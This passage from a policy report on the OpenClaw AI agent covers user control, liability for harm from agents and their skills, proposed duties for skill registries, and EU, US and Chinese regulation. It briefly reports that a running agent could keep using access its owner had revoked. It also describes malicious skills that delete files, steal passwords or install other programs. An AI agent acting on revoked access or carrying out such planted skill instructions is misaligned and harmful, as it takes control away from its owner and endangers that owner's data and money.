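Hosted models are often still the sensible choice because they tend to be more capable than anything that runs on a home computer. The risk is having no alternative ready. Only a few companies train strong models, so the next provider may impose similar limits.

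### What user control requires

User control starts with a choice of model. OpenClaw lets its owner replace Claude with another company's model or an open-weight one, but the new model may misread instructions that the old one followed. An owner who depends on an agent should therefore test a second model before the first becomes unavailable. The test can consist of a few typical tasks, including one where the model has to ask for permission. The backup should come from another provider or run on the owner's hardware, so that one suspended account can't disable both models.

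The owner's data must also be portable. OpenClaw stores its notes as plain text files, which the owner can copy to another computer or give to a different agent. A vendor that stores an agent's memory on its own servers could make it portable by letting the owner download it in a readable format. A list of past conversations would be much less useful than a file that states which airline the owner prefers and whom the agent may email. Even a good export can't include everything that makes an agent helpful, because some of it is in the vendor's software.

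Inspection matters because users can't tell from an agent's answers alone whether it serves their interests. If an agent recommends a hotel, its user would want to know which hotels it compared and whether the one it chose had paid the agent's maker. Open code lets an expert look for instructions that favour a sponsor, although it doesn't show why the model made a particular choice. Most people will never read the code, but they can benefit when independent researchers do. A log of the agent's actions is more useful to most people than the code, and a vendor can provide one without publishing its code. OpenClaw is open but has no audit log by default, which is a weakness here.

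People who leave a provider should lose only that provider's service. Someone who connects an agent through the same Google account that holds their email and photos risks losing all of them in a dispute about server load. A separate account for AI services reduces that risk. Owners who leave should withdraw the old agent's access to each service, change any passwords it had, and then check that it has stopped. Trail of Bits found that a running OpenClaw agent could keep using access its owner had revoked.

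Users can switch to another agent, but they can't make a shop or a messaging service accept it. Regulators could require large platforms to apply the same conduct rules to outside agents as to their own agents, explain each block and allow an appeal. A platform could still immediately block an agent that was stealing passwords or overloading a server, but it would have to let the agent's owner return with one that follows the rules.

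## Who is legally answerable when an agent does harm

When a shop lets in an outside agent that causes a loss, it is often unclear who has to pay, because the agent's model, software and skills may come from different people.

Suppose Tom runs OpenClaw at home and installs a free skill for sorting invoices. The skill deletes his family photos and sends his passwords to its publisher, who empties his bank account. Or suppose a fraudster tells an agent to email fake invoices to hundreds of pensioners, and some of them pay.

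Victims can't sue the agent itself, so they have to claim against a person or company. The table shows roughly who that is, but the details vary by country, and courts have decided few such cases.

| Possible defendant | Tom's loss, open ecosystem | Tom's loss, curated ecosystem | The pensioners' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill's publisher | Liable, but often anonymous | Liable, and the store may know who it is | Liable only for knowingly helping |
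| Registry or store | Possibly, if it knew and left the skill up | Possibly, also for promises about its review | Unlikely |
| Author of the agent software | Unlikely, if it gives the software away | Possibly, if the software was defective | Unlikely |
| Model developer | Unlikely | Possibly, since it often makes the software too | Unlikely, unless it knew and did nothing |
| Host | Possibly, if it sold Tom the agent as a service | Usually the same company | Unlikely, unless it knew and did nothing |
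| User | Tom bears any loss he can't recover | Tom bears any loss he can't recover | The fraudster is liable |

The fraudster's liability is the simplest to establish, because fraud is illegal whether a person or a program writes the emails. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

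The pensioners' main problem is finding the fraudster. If the agent used a hosted model, the provider has payment details and perhaps a record of the requests, which a court can order it to hand over. If the fraudster ran an open-weight model at home, no AI company has any records, and investigators have to trace the money.

Tom has a similar problem, since ClawHub's only record of the skill's publisher may be a GitHub account. OpenAI would have checked the publisher's business identity for its directory, but a criminal can take over an honest developer's account, as in the Cyberhaven attack.

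When the wrongdoer has disappeared, victims look for a company that had some control over what happened and can afford to pay damages. A curated ecosystem has such a company by definition, but an open ecosystem may not.

### Europe's product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets people claim against the maker of a defective product without proving carelessness. Companies can't use their terms of service to avoid this liability. The directive treats software as a product, including software used only through the cloud. It applies to products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

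A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Suppose a company had sold Tom an agent that runs any skill without a sandbox. Tom would have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused his loss. If the technology made this excessively difficult, he would only have to show that it was likely. If the company refused to disclose relevant evidence, the court would presume a defect.

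The company couldn't reduce its liability by blaming the thief who exploited the defect, but it could point to Tom's own carelessness, for example if he had ignored a security update.

The rules on evidence help less when the victim runs the agent. A court can order a vendor to produce its logs, but Tom has to find the evidence on his own computer, where OpenClaw keeps no audit log by default.

The directive doesn't cover most of Tom's loss anyway. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the destruction of data, with exclusions for professional use. According to its explanatory notes, leaked data and purely financial losses don't by themselves create liability. If Tom pays €400 to recover his photos and loses €8,000 from his bank account, he could probably claim only the €400. He would need another law, such as data protection or contract law, to claim the rest. The pensioners couldn't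 use the directive at all, because their loss is purely financial and the agent worked as designed.

Europe's new rules therefore do little about the theft of passwords and cryptocurrency, the harm agent users have most reason to fear from a registry.

### When open-source authors are liable

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Putting code in a public repository doesn't count as commercial by itself, and non-profit organisations are usually exempt. The exemption ends if the supplier charges for the software, or if it takes personal data in exchange and uses that data for anything besides improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

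OpenClaw's foundation is a non-profit that gives its software away, so it is probably exempt. OpenAI's donations don't obviously change this, because users pay nothing. But a court might look more closely if the foundation started acting as part of a donor's business.

Companies that build products on the same code are not exempt. Kilo, which hosts OpenClaw for paying customers, could be liable for a defect in code that volunteers wrote, even though the volunteers would not be. This is reasonable because Kilo earns money from the software and can insure itself. But Tom installed OpenClaw himself, so there is no hosting company for him to sue.

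A company can also be liable for a defective component that someone else made, if the company supplied it or agreed to its inclusion. Merely making it possible to add components, recommending certain brands or not forbidding others doesn't count as agreement. The maker of a commercial agent that lets its owner install any skill would therefore probably not be liable for the skills.

A company that presents outside plugins as part of its product takes on more legal risk. The explanatory notes give the example of a smart television marketed as including a video app. The television's maker is liable for defects in the app even if the buyer has to download it from another company's website. OpenAI and Anthropic could reply that their directories only recommend other people's plugins, but this argument weakens as a company integrates plugins more closely into its agent. The risk of liability could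 lead a cautious company to distance itself from plugins when users would be safer if it took responsibility for them.

It is also uncertain whether every skill counts as software. The directive doesn't treat information as a product, and many skills are mainly instructions in ordinary language. A court could reasonably treat these as software because an agent carries them out, but the directive was written without skills in mind.

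Registries have more protection than manufacturers. The EU's Digital Services Act gives platforms a conditional exemption when they act only as intermediaries between traders and consumers. Under the product liability directive, such a platform is liable only if it presented the product so that an average consumer would think the platform, or a trader under its control, was providing it, and then failed to identify a responsible business within a month of the victim's request. This rule may not cover a registry of free skills, since hobbyists who give skills away are not obviously traders.

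### Where the AI Act's exemptions end

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and supply AI, so it mainly aims to prevent harm rather than compensate for it. It has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover them.

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists four exemptions for open source. The broadest covers AI systems under free and open-source licences, which would include agent software such as OpenClaw. According to OpenUK's *State of Open* (2024), this exemption depends partly on how risky the system is. It doesn't cover systems supplied for a high-risk purpose, systems subject to the Act's transparency rules, or prohibited systems, such as those that manipulate people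 in ways likely to cause significant harm.

A company that turned OpenClaw into a tool for ranking job applicants would be supplying a high-risk system, and the open licence wouldn't exempt it. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The transparency rules have applied since August 2026 to agents intended to interact with people.

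The exemption for models is narrower. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) explains that the exemption removes only the duties to write technical documentation and to give information to companies that build on the model. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* adds that the licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model.

Models with "systemic risk", a category for the most powerful ones, are not exempt from these duties. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and tool use when deciding whether it belongs in that category. An open-weight model that is very good at running agents is therefore more likely to lose the exemption. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary, so its approach may change.

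### American law

In the United States, victims rely mostly on older laws. The publisher who stole Tom's passwords would have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the hacking law that Amazon used against Perplexity. A claim against the registry is harder, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects online services from liability for material that other people provide.

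In 2024 a federal appeals court applied Section 230 to a case much like Tom's. Apple's App Store had listed Toast Plus, a fake wallet app that stole cryptocurrency. The court held that Section 230 blocked claims that Apple should have kept the app out. Section 230 did not block claims about Apple's own statements that the store was safe, but the court dismissed those for other reasons.

A curated store in the United States may therefore face more legal risk from the promises it makes than from the products it lists. This gives Anthropic a legal reason, in addition to honesty, to state the limits of its connector reviews. Section 230 may protect a model developer less than it protects a store, because a victim can argue that the model's output is the developer's own material.

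Public authorities can act even when individual victims can't afford to sue. *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties* (Bouzoukas, 2026) suggests that the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general could enforce rules for extension marketplaces as consumer protection.

### Minimum duties for registries

Bouzoukas, a technologist who works on platform governance, begins with an example like Tom's, set in an office. A finance team installs an extension to reconcile invoices, and a week later a supplier calls because the agent has forwarded a confidential attachment. Nobody can establish which extension ran or what it sent. The marketplace can't confirm who published the extension, whether it changed after installation or whether disabling it stops it.

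The proposal's six duties describe well what a user would want after a theft, but a registry for self-hosted agents could fulfil only some of them by itself.

| Proposed duty | Could a volunteer registry do it alone? |
|---|---|
| Verify the publisher and track versions | Partly. Checking a digital signature is cheap, but checking a legal identity is not |
| Disclose what an extension can access, and limit it to what it needs | Partly. The registry can require a disclosure but can't enforce the limits |
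| Restrict risky actions by default | No. The agent software controls this |
| Give users a readable record of what ran | No. The agent software has to keep the record |
| Disable an extension so that it stops running | Only if the agent software checks a block list |
| Remove abusive extensions within a stated time and notify users | Partly. It needs people on call and a way to reach users |

Bouzoukas writes that smaller marketplaces can implement these basic measures but doesn't estimate the cost. The table suggests that a lack of technical control is as much of an obstacle as money. The duties suit a company that runs both the store and the agent. OpenClaw's registry could fulfil most of them only if the agent software were changed. The foundation could make those changes once for every user, for example by turning on an audit log and having the software check for withdrawn skills.

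If users couldn't override a block list, whoever controlled it could disable any skill, including one that a company or government merely disliked. Letting users override it after a clear warning would still protect most of them. The list also wouldn't remove other programs that a skill had already installed.

Activity records should also stay on the user's computer. If a registry collected them, its operators could see what thousands of people's agents were doing, and the registry would be an obvious target for thieves.

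Bouzoukas also wants marketplaces to publish the share of extensions with verified publishers and clear disclosures, and the typical time taken to disable and to remove an extension once the marketplace has judged it malicious. These figures would take little effort to publish and would help users compare registries, provided that outsiders can check them against the records, as Bouzoukas proposes. Without such checks, a registry could make its response look faster by measuring from some time after it judged the extension malicious.

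The proposal doesn't require human review before publication. Such review would take more work. If two automatic checks narrowed ClawHub's 67,453 skills by the same proportion as in the earlier example, where 230 of 20,000 remained, about 780 would be left. One person would need nearly ten working weeks to read them at half an hour each, and new uploads would keep arriving. ClawHub could probably manage this with its sponsors' help, but a few weekend volunteers could not.

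Some publishers would leave a registry that became stricter. A skill is a set of files, so its author can put it on GitHub and share the link. Criminals would have the strongest reason to move, and they have already spread malicious skills through GitHub and other registries. Developers who need anonymity might also leave if the registry required legal names.

Nobody has measured how many publishers would leave. Android users got most of their apps from the official store even though they could get them elsewhere. If agent users behave similarly, rules for the largest registries would protect most of them even if some publishers left. It would therefore make sense to apply the full duties only to registries above a certain number of installs, and to ask small registries for little more than a contact address and prompt removal. A threshold based on revenue would work less well, because a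 free registry can spread malware just as widely as a paid one.

### China's measures on OpenClaw

In March 2026, Chinese authorities warned government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, not to install OpenClaw on office devices. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reports that several also had to tell their superiors about existing installations, for security checks and possible removal. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* calls this a ban in its headline, but the notices Bloomberg's sources described were warnings, and they didn't stop private individuals from using OpenClaw.

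At the same time, several local governments were offering money for projects based on OpenClaw. Caixin's *Business Brief (March 11)* (2026) reports these incentives alongside a warning from the national computer emergency team that attackers could take full control of the software. The two policies can coexist, because a government can want companies to experiment with agents and still keep agents off a bank's computers.

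The advice to the public was mostly sensible. A platform run by the industry ministry published six dos and six don'ts, which recommend official versions, minimal permissions and a second confirmation before the agent deletes files or sends data. They also advise users to read a ClawHub skill's code before installing it, and to avoid any skill that requires them to download a ZIP file, run a shell script or enter a password. Avoiding such skills would have helped against ClawHavoc, whose skills included instructions to install another program. But it would also rule out some legitimate skills, and most people can't judge the code they are advised to read.

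*China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls* (MLex, 2026) reports that the Ministry of State Security issued its own safety manual. A few days later, the emergency team and an industry association advised people to run OpenClaw only on a dedicated device or in an isolated environment. They also asked cloud companies to assess and strengthen the security of the servers they offer. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports an official alert that remote access needs no authentication. That alert was too broad, because Censys found that most exposed installations did require a token.

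These measures protect users and state secrets from attacks but do little to stop a fraudster, who can ignore the advice. By September the United States had more OpenClaw installations than China (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China*). The warnings may have contributed, but so may a loss of interest after the spring craze.

China has since adopted a broader policy on agents, in guidelines that three national bodies issued on 8 May. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presents them as a way to promote the industry as well as regulate it. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a translation. The guidelines distinguish decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's permission and decisions the agent may make alone. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide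 where companies may use agents, and can require registration, testing and recalls. For everyday office work and entertainment, the guidelines rely mostly on self-assessment, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

A recall works well for a product that a company controls, but no company controls a self-hosted copy of OpenClaw. Under the guidelines, officials should also guide distribution platforms towards fair rules that define each side's responsibilities. This has a similar aim to Bouzoukas's proposal, but it leaves the duties undefined.

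On 7 September, China's highest court issued a 24-article opinion on AI disputes that covers fault, platform liability and evidence (MLex, *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open*, 2026). Before then, Chinese courts had sometimes reached different results in AI cases, according to Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*.

For generative AI that runs as software, the court requires the victim to prove fault as well as harm, which is the opposite of the EU's approach to defective products. Yablonskaya (2026) adds in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that, under the official commentary, the more autonomous a system is, the greater the duty of care its developers and providers have relative to users. A company that sells an agent would therefore have to be more careful than one that sells a chatbot.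 This suits agents because users can't check each step of a task they have delegated.

### Standards for agents

Standards could make it easier to decide what counts as careful behaviour, but most standards work on agents is voluntary. NIST, the American standards agency, runs an *AI Agent Standards Initiative* that covers security and interoperability, and describes its role as producing voluntary guidelines for industry-led standards. The law firm Pillsbury reports that NIST has also sought views from the finance, healthcare and education sectors, and published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for agents. That work could eventually help with the lack of identity credentials for self-hosted agents, but the concept paper creates no legal duties.

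In Asia, governments are more closely involved. China's first national standard for connecting agents, published in June 2026, gives them digital identities, according to *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026). In November, a state research institute and companies including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent launched a convention on agents. Its eight commitments include security, interoperability and user protection. *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) describes the convention as self-regulatory.

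HKU's *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见- Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) contrasts the framework for agents that Singapore published in January with China's more top-down approach. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) acknowledges that agents like OpenClaw can improve productivity, and directs readers to a government case study on using OpenClaw responsibly.

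| Measure | Is it binding? | Whom it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| EU product liability directive | Yes, through national law | Commercial makers of software |
| EU AI Act | Yes, with exemptions for open source | Suppliers and professional users of AI |
| Chinese notices about office devices | In practice, for those who received them | State agencies, state-owned companies and banks |
| China's dos and don'ts for OpenClaw | No | Anyone who runs OpenClaw |
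| China's November convention | No | The 20 founding organisations |
| NIST's guidelines for agents | No | Developers who choose to follow them |
| Singapore's advisory | No | Organisations and people who use agents |
| Bouzoukas's six duties | No, only a proposal | Extension marketplaces |

Voluntary standards can still gain legal force. A court deciding whether a company was careless may consider what a recognised standard recommended. Governments can also write a standard into their contracts for buying agents, as Bouzoukas suggests for marketplace records. A vendor seeking such a contract would have to comply, and its other customers might benefit too. Volunteers who don't sell to governments would feel little of this pressure, so a registry like ClawHub would probably adopt such standards only if its sponsors or users asked for them.
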